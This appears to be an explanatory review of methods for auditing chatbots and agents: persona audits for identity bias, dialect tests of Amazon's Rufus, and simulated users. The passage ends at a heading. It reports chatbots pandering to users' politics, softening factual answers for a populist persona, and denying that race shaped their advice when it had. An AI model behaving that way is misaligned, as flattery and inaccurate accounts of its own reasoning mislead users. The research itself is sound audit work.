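# Auditing and Observing Language-Model Assistants and Agents: Personas, Simulated Users, Usage Logs and Fieldwork

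## What are algorithm audits, sociotechnical audits and workplace ethnography?

An algorithm audit examines a computer system's behavior from the outside. Researchers send the system many inputs, record the outputs and infer its properties from the pattern. A sociotechnical audit also tests how the system's users respond. Workplace ethnography is older than either method and does not have to involve computers. A researcher spends months or years among people at work, watches and interviews them, and describes how they actually do the job.

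Researchers first used these methods to study landlords, employers, search engines, advertising systems and welfare software. Since about 2023 they have also used them to study language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text in reply to text. Some of these products can also run code, send messages or place orders for a user. As people hand them more work, it matters more who decides what happens in a given case, and it is an open question whether researchers can find this out with methods built to study landlords and search engines. The methods' strengths and gaps are easiest to understand in the settings where they were first used.

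### From housing tests to software

The algorithm audit grew out of the discrimination audit. In a housing audit, for example, two people of different races apply for the same flat with the same income and the same story. If landlords across a city show flats to applicants of one race and tell the others that the flats are taken, race is the most likely explanation. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it further back, to civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s that worked with researchers to document discrimination when no civil-rights statute forbade it. Those groups could rely only on persuasion, and some took their findings to the businesses they had tested.

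In hiring audits, researchers largely replaced live testers with fictitious résumés. No two testers match in every respect except race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly help to produce it. Résumés avoid both problems. In the best-known study of this kind, which Vecchione and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements and found that employers called Black applicants back markedly less often than equally qualified white ones. But a name may suggest other things besides race, and a résumé tests only the first step of hiring, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the process. One review covered more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 went as far as the job offer, although the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the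 callback.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms the way housing audits test landlords. Their first example was SABRE, a flight-reservation system built by American Airlines, which travel agents used to book seats on many airlines. It tended to list American's own flights first, and the company's president told Congress that this preference was the reason for building it. In 1984 regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Most platforms face no such order, so outsiders need another way to examine them.

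Two things changed in the move to software. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company, since a single firm may handle nearly all of a country's searches. It also takes many more tests than a team of hired actors could carry out. Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs:

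- In a *code audit*, researchers read the program or its rules, as the 1984 order allowed anyone to do with SABRE's ranking criteria.
- In a *noninvasive user audit*, ordinary users tell researchers what a platform has shown them, for instance by sharing their searches and the results.
- In a *scraping audit*, a script sends a platform repeated queries; a journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix web addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.
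- In a *sock-puppet audit*, programs pose as users. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, give the example of AdFisher, a tool with which researchers in 2015 found that Google showed more advertisements for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as male.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, people do the sock puppets' work, for instance when paid volunteers around the world run the same web search and send in what they get.

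Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, mainly for legal reasons. US computer-crime law could treat fake accounts and automated queries as unauthorised access, but a person paid to use a website is unlikely to break it. The researchers also doubted that reading code would reveal discrimination, because no line of a ranking program is openly discriminatory and the program's behaviour depends on the personal data it receives. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what part of it did.

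Later work largely supported this emphasis on observing outputs. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public systems and listed code auditing among the neglected methods. Most of the audits examined distortion (29), such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, or discrimination (21). *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a way to access data from very large platforms, but that the AI Act as adopted gives them no such access. Without access, researchers can do little except query a system and examine its answers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, still divides behavioural audits into sock-puppet and crowdsourced ones, and acknowledges that low reproducibility remains a weakness of the field.

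### Adding the users

Bandy left nine papers out of his review because they examined how people experience an algorithm and did not test the algorithm itself. This is a reasonable way to sort papers, but it means a system can pass an audit and still do harm in use, or fail one and do no harm. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face-recognition product, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have required 99% confidence for a match. The testers had used the default setting of 80%, and replied that police would probably do the same. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the dispute, conclude that auditors should test systems under actual conditions of use, which requires knowing what those conditions are.

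Lam and colleagues define a sociotechnical audit as an algorithm audit combined with a *user audit*. In their terms, an algorithm audit changes the inputs to a system and observes its outputs, while a user audit changes the system outputs a person receives and observes the effect on that person.

They tried it on targeted advertising. They had 244 adults in the United States install a browser extension, which recorded every advertisement they received for one week. The researchers then paired the participants at random, and for the second week the extension replaced each person's advertisements with ones targeted at their partner. At the end of each week, participants rated how interesting the advertisements were on a scale from 1 to 7. Average interest fell from 3.89 for people's own advertisements to 2.74 for their partner's. This suggests that targeting works, although even people's own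 advertisements scored slightly below the neutral point of 4.

Only a user audit could have produced the second result. After a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, people rated them about 17% more interesting than they had at the midpoint, while interest in their own fell by less than 2%. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like good targeting may be familiarity. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the first, because in the main statistical model the study week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised an advertisement, and the growing interest appeared in follow-up comparisons. The study also lasted only two weeks, and participants still saw their usual advertisements on their phones, which Lam and colleagues think made the effect look smaller than it was.

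A full sociotechnical audit requires auditors to change what the user receives, which they often cannot do. They can use a browser extension to rewrite a web page, but they cannot have judges sentence real defendants with a different risk-scoring program each week. Lam and colleagues cite an investigation of such a program as a case where a full sociotechnical audit was impossible. For the most serious decisions, researchers mostly have to observe without intervening.

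### Watching people work

Ethnography is research by prolonged observation and interviews in the place where people live or work. It can show more of the hiring process than the résumé audits, which covered only the callback. Rivera's ethnography of recruitment at elite firms distinguished nine stages between first contact and final deliberation. According to Vecchione and colleagues, she found that privileged applicants had an advantage throughout, partly because of signs of social class that emerged only in interviews.

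Before chatbots, ethnographers studied how child welfare workers used algorithms. Caseworkers at one US agency had to assess each child with an algorithm called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), which summarizes this line of research, describes two years of ethnography at a single agency. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports that CANS had come to be used mainly to set payments to foster parents.

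The fieldworkers learned things that no set of test inputs would have revealed. Caseworkers routinely exaggerated children's behaviour because a higher score meant a higher payment, without which they could not keep placements going. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes how newcomers learned from experienced colleagues to raise the scores without attracting attention. Supervisors disagreed about what was to blame. One said that "case managers are being pressured into scoring children higher" and that they did not understand the tool. Another blamed the tool itself, which they saw as a means of bartering children for money. The paper calls the practice gaming, then argues that "repair work" fits better, since caseworkers were putting in extra labour to mend what the algorithm had disrupted.

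If an auditor had examined CANS instead, she would have entered invented children who differed in one answer and recorded how the score changed. She might have found the scoring perfectly consistent, but she could not have known that caseworkers were choosing the answers with the payment in mind.

Two years of ethnography at one agency provide little evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere, and a fieldworker cannot change one factor while holding the others constant. People may also behave better, or more guardedly, when a researcher is present. A long stay reduces this effect but probably does not remove it.

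### What changes with a language model

Most audits before chatbots recorded something easy to count, such as a callback or the presence of an advertisement. A language model returns paragraphs, and two answers to the same medical question may differ in tone, length or whether they include a warning, so auditors must decide which differences matter before they can count anything. A model also usually chooses its words partly at random and can give different answers to identical questions. Auditors therefore need many repetitions to learn how much two answers differ when nothing about the user has changed. Metaxa, Park and colleagues noted in their monograph *Auditing Algorithms* (2021) that changeable material was already a problem with feeds and search results.

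The inputs are also open-ended. A search audit could use a fixed list of queries, but each answer in a long conversation depends on the earlier answers and the person's replies, so the auditor cannot write the whole script in advance. Some assistants also keep notes on a user between conversations, so a sock puppet with a new account may receive different answers from a person with a year of history. The older distinction between scraping and sock puppets is useful here. Sandvig and colleagues treat scraping separately because a researcher who sends queries by script is not in the same position as a user. The same is true of an auditor who queries a model through its API, the programming interface that software uses, and so bypasses the consumer product with its stored memory and standing instructions.

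Auditors can also use language models to create test personas. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write fictional people with weekly schedules and browsing histories, in sets whose members differed mainly in one attribute, such as age or income. The researchers then loaded each history into a browser and compared the advertisements that came back. Clearly different personas got different advertisements and similar personas got similar ones, as an auditor would hope. The method's weakness is that personas in a set can also differ in other ways. A model that changes a persona's income may change its hobbies to match, and expert reviewers did notice some stereotyping. The résumé researchers had the same problem with names.

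The largest change is that models can now take actions. When a model can send an email or delete a file, its reply may be the least important part of what it did, and a record of the text alone will mislead. Real-world tests can also affect other people. Bandy's list of methods includes the *carrier puppet*, a fake user whose activity affects genuine users. Such effects were a side issue in advertising audits, but an auditor who asks an agent to book forty restaurant tables makes those tables unavailable to other diners.

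### Who decides and who answers for it

An office manager needs a hall for a staff party. She asks an *assistant*, a language model that answers a person in conversation, which of three halls to choose, then reads the answer and makes the booking. The assistant can affect the party only through what she decides to do. The next year she uses an *agent*, a language model with tools, in this case access to her email and the company's bank card. She tells it the number of guests and the budget, and it compares the halls, picks one and pays the deposit. She has *delegated* the choice of hall, meaning that she has handed it to an AI system, but she still set the budget herself.

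*Decision authority* is the power to settle what happens in a case. In the second year, authority over the choice of hall moved to the agent. *Accountability* is the duty to justify a decision and bear its consequences, and it stayed with the manager. When a colleague who uses a wheelchair arrives to find steps at the only entrance, everyone rightly expects the manager to answer for it.

In writing on audits, "accountability" usually means the accountability of the organisation under examination. Lam and colleagues use it this way when they describe accountability as the end goal of every audit. An audit showing that the agent ignores wheelchair access would be evidence against the company that built it, but it would not show whether the manager had a chance to notice the steps or what her employer said to her afterwards.

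The type of product doesn't settle who has authority either. If the manager books whichever hall the assistant names first without looking at the other two, the assistant has in effect made the choice, even though she pressed the button. If she checks the agent's pick before it pays, which is a simple form of *oversight*, she keeps the final say, provided that she really looks. The official procedure can also overstate or understate a person's authority. On paper, the algorithm left the caseworkers with CANS no discretion over its result. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* reports that many of them described gaming the inputs as the only way to exercise any, and that they did so.

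## Do chatbots answer differently depending on who the user seems to be?

Chatbots do answer differently, but how often, and in whose favour, depends heavily on how the chatbot learned who the user is. Researchers found this by adapting the résumé audit. They invent a user identity, called a *persona*, and convey it to a model through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. They then compare the answers that different personas get to the same question.

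### The matched-persona design

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of ChatGPT by its maker OpenAI, give an example that shows how the design works. A user asks ChatGPT to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The letters can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and nothing in the request settles which. An audit built on this request has six steps:

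1. *Choose a task.* This one is useful because the model has to guess what the user means.
2. *Vary one identity cue.* In one version of the test ChatGPT's stored notes give the user's name as Ashley, and in the other as Anthony.
3. *Hold the rest fixed.* Both versions use the same model, settings and wording.
4. *Sample many answers.* Two single answers could differ by chance.
5. *Score the answers.* Here the auditor only has to count teaching projects and engineering projects.
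6. *Compare.* The auditor checks whether the two names got different mixes, and whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

ChatGPT gave the two names different mixes of responses. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in the prompt, the difference disappeared. The result from a single prompt can depend on a word unrelated to identity, so audits repeat the comparison over thousands of requests.

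The third step becomes difficult when the cue is something other than a name. An auditor who rewrites a question in dialect also changes the question, and the model may react to the rewriting. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared users who state their race or nationality with users who write in dialect, and followed a "minimal edit" rule to limit this problem. For Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, this meant adding particles such as "lah" and dropping some pronouns but keeping the request's keywords. The paper acknowledges that the edited prompts contain signals of dialect and may not match how native speakers would write.

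### OpenAI's test of names

Most research on AI fairness concerns people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness and contrast it with *first-person fairness*, which is fairness towards the person using the chatbot. First-person fairness matters a great deal for a product like ChatGPT, because people may use a chatbot more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

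The researchers started with 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply would have led the user to write different later messages. They used a language model to help sort the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or solving a maths problem, in nine domains, such as employment and travel. These tasks covered about a third of what users asked for. For each request, they generated new answers as if the user had a name that Americans associate with women or men and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people.

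Another model, GPT-4o, then rated pairs of answers. At first the researchers told it which answer had gone to which group, and it labelled almost every difference a harmful stereotype. Sometimes it contradicted itself by giving the same label after they swapped the groups. So they hid the groups and asked which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither.

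They also had to subtract coincidence. Suppose Ashley and Anthony each get teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time. In a quarter of random pairs, Ashley will get teaching and Anthony engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter the opposite will happen. The score for a request is therefore

harm = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair),

which is zero in this case, as it should be. Averaging over requests gives the rate for a task or for the whole product.

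For gender, the rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of English chats for each of the six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Rates were highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The accuracy and clarity of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger in models tested before reinforcement learning, which companies use to steer a model towards preferred answers.

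These figures depend on how accurately the model rated the pairs, so the researchers had people judge a sample of the same pairs. For gender, the model's ratings and the average human ratings correlated at 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreed on the direction in 90% of cases. The correlation fell to 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, where the model and the people agreed on the direction only 42% of the time. The study's low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less trustworthy than its low rates of gender stereotyping.

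OpenAI was also auditing its own product with private chats, so nobody outside the company can rerun the audit. The researchers did publish the format in which ChatGPT receives a user's profile, so that others can imitate it. They acknowledge that changing a name misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they write about. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

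### What users reveal without saying it

People can let a chatbot know who they are without giving a name. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, distinguish *explicit cues*, such as "keep in mind, I am Black", from *implicit* ones. They tested two implicit cues, writing in a dialect and mentioning something the model associates with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

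They composed about 120,000 requests for advice on which American universities to consider or which neighbourhoods to live in, and sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then looked up each recommended place in US government statistics and recorded what share of its people were of the user's race, so no one had to judge whether an answer was stereotyped.

When users stated their race, chatbots recommended places with a clearly higher share of people of that race, unless the users were White. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant. Users who gave no cue about their race got advice close to what White users got, so removing every sign of identity from a request does not make the answer neutral.

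The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. When Black users asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about neighbourhoods without giving any identity cue, the recommended places were on average 12.5% Black. When the request contained a cue, the average was 36.5% if the model said race had played a part and 17.1% if it said race had not. Models nearly always said race had played a part when non-White users had stated their race, except for Asian users asking about universities. When the cue was implicit, they said so at most 7.7% of the time. The gap between 12.5% and 17.1% is modest, but a user has no way to notice it, and asking the chatbot would not reliably reveal it.

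*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real people's conversations as the cue to who the user was. The researchers took 8,011 recorded conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that includes each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other details. They added a fixed question to the end of each conversation, as if the same person had asked it, and gave the result to two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. Each called for yes, no or a number, and the answer should not have depended on who was asking, which a doctor checked for the medical questions.

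Kearney and colleagues report two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of questions on which a model's answers to one group differed significantly from its answers to a reference group. It exceeded 50% in some fields, such as when comparing Black with White users or women with men. *Bias* is a difference that runs in the same direction across all the questions in a field, and it was much smaller. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400, with non-White users mostly receiving the lower figure. So a model can answer a group differently on half the questions while the differences largely cancel out across the field, but a person who asks about a symptom on which the answer changed is still affected.

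The experiment shows that a person's earlier conversation changes later answers, but it doesn't show that style of speech is the cause, so the title of their paper claims more than the design can support. Some people may have stated their identity outright in the earlier conversation. The groups may also have talked about different things, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) cites parallel work by Neplenbroek and colleagues, which found that the topic of a past conversation is an important predictor of the advice that follows. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users may partly be a difference between countries. For medicine and law, the researchers also deliberately kept the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small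 nudge is most likely to change the answer.

### The dialect audit and Amazon's Rufus

To measure how a person's way of writing affects a chatbot's answers, an auditor has to keep the content constant and change the grammar. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that earlier dialect audits did not do this. Some paired tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' versions in Standard American English. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words, so a model might be reacting to the swearing. People also rarely give chatbots tweets as prompts.

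Their framework tests for *quality-of-service harms*, which occur when a product fails to work equally well for different people. The auditor picks a chatbot, collects questions its users would really ask, converts each question into several dialects, records the answers, and checks whether their quality differs. Ideally, the researchers would have speakers of each dialect write the questions. As a cheaper substitute, they recommend Multi-VALUE, a program that changes a sentence's grammar using fixed rules from a database compiled by linguists. They advise against using a language model to convert the questions because these models exaggerate dialects.

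They tested the framework on Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They took example questions that Amazon had published, converted them into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and made further versions without capitals, without punctuation or with typing errors. They typed all 720 prompts into the app by hand. Rufus's answers to African American, Indian and Singaporean English were wrong significantly more often than its answers to Standard American English, and typing errors made wrong answers even more common.

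Much of the difference came from the verb "to be", which African American and Singaporean English often omit. Rufus responded wrongly 6% of the time (6 of 108) to questions about a product on the screen such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the verb was left out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it responded wrongly 69% of the time (25 of 36), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

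The numbers are small, and Amazon may since have changed the product. Because a program produced the dialect, Harvey and colleagues treat the result as evidence of bias against text in African American English, but not of bias against Black customers. Other audits could limit their claims in the same way. Nobody has shown how often Black customers drop the verb when they type a question to Rufus. The researchers also tested a copy of Rufus, made by giving GPT-4o mini instructions said to be Rufus's own. The copy agreed with the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to ask for clarification, but without Amazon's product data the researchers could not use it to check whether answers were right.

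### Bias or wanted personalization?

A shopping assistant that doesn't tell some users whether a jacket can be washed clearly serves them badly, but most differences are harder to judge. A Black student who asks about universities and receives a list of historically Black colleges may be delighted, or may feel that the chatbot has steered her away from universities it would have suggested to a White student with the same grades.

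Kantharuban and colleagues give arguments for and against tailoring a chatbot's answers to a user's identity. Landlords and lenders in American cities long confined Black residents to certain districts, so a chatbot that guesses a user's race and suggests neighbourhoods accordingly may repeat the pattern. A guess based on someone's tastes can also be wrong, since people of any race enjoy Japanese films. But a chatbot that ignores identity falls back on defaults that suit White users, and everyone else gets a worse service. They conclude that a model should use identity only where the user wants it to, and should tell the user when it does. Eloundou and colleagues similarly note that a name is an unreliable guide to a person's background, which is a reason to ignore it, but that an answer tailored to the likely user may be more useful on average.

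The disagreement depends on facts that an audit could collect. The simplest approach is to use questions whose correct answer does not depend on the user's identity. Tonneau and colleagues reserve the word "bias" for differences between groups on such questions. Their salary prompts gave the job, city, education and experience, so race should not have affected the answers. But the correct answer can depend on identity even when it seems not to. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) points out that extreme tiredness with nausea is a heart-attack symptom for many women, so a chatbot may be right to send women to a doctor more readily for those symptoms.

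When a question has no correct answer, one can check whether tailored advice reflects what people in the group actually do. Kantharuban and colleagues did this for users who had stated their race. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black population of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, while those recommended by Gemini 1.5 Pro contained more than half. Advice that sends almost everyone in a group to the same few places looks much more like a stereotype than knowledge of the person. The wording also differed. Even when dialect was the only cue, advice to Hispanic applicants more often mentioned lenient admissions, and advice to Black applicants more often mentioned part-time work. Not every such difference is troubling. For example, models told users who had stated that they were Black about agricultural programmes, and some historically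 Black universities, such as North Carolina A&T, began as agricultural and mechanical colleges.

The most direct evidence would come from users. Weeber and colleagues cite a study in which tailoring answers by demographic group made them more helpful on average, but that does not show that people agreed to the guesses behind the tailoring. The studies above used invented requests or replayed old ones, so they had no users to ask. The advertising experiment by Lam and colleagues, in which participants saw advertisements chosen for someone else, suggests a way to ask them. Researchers could show each person the answer meant for her and the answer meant for someone of another race, without labels, and ask which she prefers. They could then tell her what the chatbot had guessed about her and ask again. If she preferred the tailored answer both times, it would be fair to call it personalization.

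All of these tests assume a user who reads the answer and can ignore it. A person who asks an agent to find her a flat may see only the three viewings it has arranged. If the agent has read her email, it may know her name, her church and years of her writing, and it could use them to rule out half the city without her knowing. An auditor could still use the matched design, giving two clients' agents the same errand and budget but different mailboxes, then comparing the streets and rents of the flats they pick. Scoring would be easy because bookings can be counted, but it would be very hard to make two believable mailboxes that differ only in the client's race.

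### One persona, six cues

Many audits draw a conclusion about a group of people from a single cue. In January 2026, two teams tested whether the choice of cue matters.

Weeber and colleagues conveyed ten personas, defined by gender, age or race and ethnicity, in six ways. Four used either a name or a plain statement of identity, placed in the user's own message or in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. The other two used earlier conversations, either from real people or written by a language model. They put 1,666 questions to seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and collected about 10.5 million answers. The questions ranged from medical advice to who was at fault in a personal quarrel.

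The number of differences the researchers found between personas, such as women and men, depended on the cue used to signal the persona, even though the answers produced by different cues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96. They tested for significant differences in 24 combinations of task and demographic variable. They found differences in 1 of the 24 with names in the system prompt, in 20 with a statement of identity in the user's message, and in 9 with real people's earlier conversations, which they consider the most natural cue. In only two of those nine did any other cue produce exactly the same differences.

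Both results can hold because most of the variation in answers comes from the question. A user who reports an alarming symptom will probably be told to see a doctor whatever her name is, and this raises the correlation for every cue. An audit measures the small remaining differences between personas, and those vary with the cue used. On two of the tasks, the gap between Black and White personas reversed when the researchers stated race outright instead of supplying a past conversation.

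Tonneau and colleagues measured how cues about the user changed a model's answers by subtracting the answer it gave without a cue. They compared names, stated identity, past conversations and dialect, using 14.8 million prompts on health, salaries and law. They tested three models, including GPT-5.2, which they queried through its API. The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Two different cues for the same race changed the answers in only moderately similar ways (a correlation of about 0.66), while the same type of cue for two different races changed them in nearly identical ways (about 0.98).

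They then counted how often an auditor using one cue would reach a different conclusion from an auditor using several. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the results clearly favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with at least one other. A single cue gave a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues say that a single-cue audit would therefore get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That slightly overstates the finding, because the majority of four imperfect cues may also be wrong. Still, this is a lot of disagreement for a method mainly used to find which group does worse.

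Part of the explanation is that models often don't interpret the cue as the auditor intends. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time if the prompt stated their race, about 10% of the time from dialect, and less than 2% of the time from past conversations. But a cue can change the answer even when the model doesn't guess the user's race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It was probably reacting to unfamiliar grammar, much as Rufus did.

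OpenAI tested names that ChatGPT had stored, which is close to the cue that produced the fewest differences for Weeber and colleagues. Its rate of under 0.1% applies to chats in which ChatGPT knew a name and little else, and can't be extended to users whose history or grammar reveals more about them. GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name was stored in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in a profile written by the user. Audits that write "I am Black" into the request measure a strong effect that few real users trigger.

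Tonneau and colleagues recommend that auditors use several cues that people actually give, report the result for each, and check what each cue conveys besides identity. The last step is the hardest, because more natural cues convey more of this other information. A claim about one particular cue is safer. For example, the finding that Rufus failed when shoppers left out "is" doesn't depend on what any other cue would have shown.

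## Can simulated users stand in for real people in long conversations?

Simulated users can replace people in some tests. A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that plays the human side of a conversation. Tests with simulated users rank chatbots in roughly the same order as tests with people, and they can show how a chatbot treats someone who keeps pressing the same opinion. There is less evidence that simulated users behave like the people they imitate, and they are a poor guide to how a person changes over weeks of using the same assistant.

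Most of the matched-persona audits compared answers to a single question, but some behaviour appears only later in a conversation. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the last election was stolen, and it corrects him. He objects, and it says his worries are understandable. By his tenth message it may be accepting claims it rejected at first. This would be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An auditor can't script such a conversation or replay a recorded one, because each of the man's messages has to respond to what the chatbot just said.

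### How to build a simulated user

Researchers get around this by having a second language model write the user's messages. The set-up has four parts:

- The *profile* describes the user, for example her background, opinions and way of writing.
- The *goal* states what she wants from the conversation and when she should end it.
- The *user model* takes the profile and goal as its instructions, reads each reply from the chatbot and writes her next message.
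- The *judge* scores the finished transcript. It can be a person, a formula or another language model.

*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, used this set-up to test whether chatbots tell people different things depending on their politics. The researchers wrote five profiles: a populist right-wing activist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and a progressive activist. Each had confrontational, curious and affirming versions, for a total of 15 simulated users. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote their messages.

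Each simulated user tried to persuade the chatbot of its views on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Its profile listed its beliefs on these topics, but it never stated a political label. The instructions told it to write messages like short social media posts and to end the chat with one codeword if it had persuaded the chatbot, or another if it never would. The researchers ran each of the 15 users 100 times against ChatGPT running GPT-4o, then repeated the study with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They collected the data in early 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's newer models.

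### What the five personas heard

The simplest of Bisbee and colleagues' three measures was which news outlets the chatbots recommended. Both chatbots matched outlets to the user's politics. When Grok recommended an outlet that the ratings company AllSides places on the right, the user was one of the two conservatives 95% of the time. When it recommended one on the left, the user was one of the two liberals 81% of the time.

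The second measure was agreement. According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because the simulated user decided when the chatbot had agreed, so the user's temperament affects the result. Confrontational users reported agreement in about 67% of conversations on average, compared with 82% for curious users and 87% for affirming ones. Bisbee and colleagues write that the confrontational tone drew the strongest pandering, but on this measure it drew the least from four of the five personas. The results still support a weaker version of their main point, because confrontational users almost never conceded and still reported winning at least half the time.

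A chatbot that agrees with a user isn't always pandering. It could honestly accept both the populist's belief that people have a right to question official medical claims and the liberal's belief that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

The third measure avoids these problems. Before ending each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions, whoever the user had been. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT plainly denied this about 60–70% of the time after talking to the populist, and more than 85% of the time after talking to the centrist or either liberal. Its other answers were usually softer rather than false. For example, it acknowledged "concerns" before stating that investigations had found no evidence.

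The effect depended on the question. ChatGPT rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good in nearly every conversation, and it attributed global warming to human activity regardless of the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question gave ChatGPT more room to hedge.

### Speed and carry-over

The researchers also tracked the conversations turn by turn. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how closely the chatbot's list matched the user's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across personas and tones. Each further turn added only 0.0016, which would come to about 0.016 over ten turns, so most of the matching was there from the start. The main exception was the populist, whose conversations began further apart and converged quickly. The score is flawed because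 a reply that restates the user's point in order to reject it will also match closely.

The users discussed the three topics in random order, so the researchers could check whether one argument affected the next. Scores rose by about 0.0055 with each later place in the order, which suggests that earlier arguments had a small effect on the chatbot.

A further test used restaurants and books to check whether the effect extends to non-political subjects. The progressive activist received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, compared with 20% under an equal split among the five personas. But these places made up only about 1% of its recommendations, and it suggested bars, Italian restaurants and American food about equally to all five personas.

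The differences were larger for books. Of ChatGPT's recommendations of conservative authors, 53% went to the populist and 2% to the progressive activist. But books are a weaker test of carry-over, because some of the authors, such as the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, write about the subjects the users had been arguing over. A user's politics could also carry into separate chats through ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied how these two features change its answers.

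Grok behaved similarly, so the pattern isn't limited to one company. It recommended Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did, but it still adjusted to each of them. Its rate of plain denials on the question about illegal voting fell from about 75% with liberals to 65% with the populist, a smaller drop than ChatGPT's.

### The check against real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT through a free website. It contains about 838,000 conversations in English, but the researchers found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative.

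They therefore compared vocabulary, using 60 pairs of terms that American liberals and conservatives use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". They scored each user's words and ChatGPT's replies from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms), leaving out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political slant. Across 7,674 political conversations, a one-point rise in the user's score went with a rise of 0.32 in ChatGPT's. The figure stayed the same after they accounted for topic, country and model, and was 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person.

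This shows that ChatGPT echoes real users' political vocabulary, but not that it comes to agree with them, since a reply that debunks a claim about "voter fraud" will probably contain those words too. Most of the political conversations were a single question and answer, so they can't confirm any effect that builds up over time. Bisbee and colleagues say the check doesn't replicate their main study. They also treat the main results as an upper bound, because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

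### Do simulated and real users give the same verdict?

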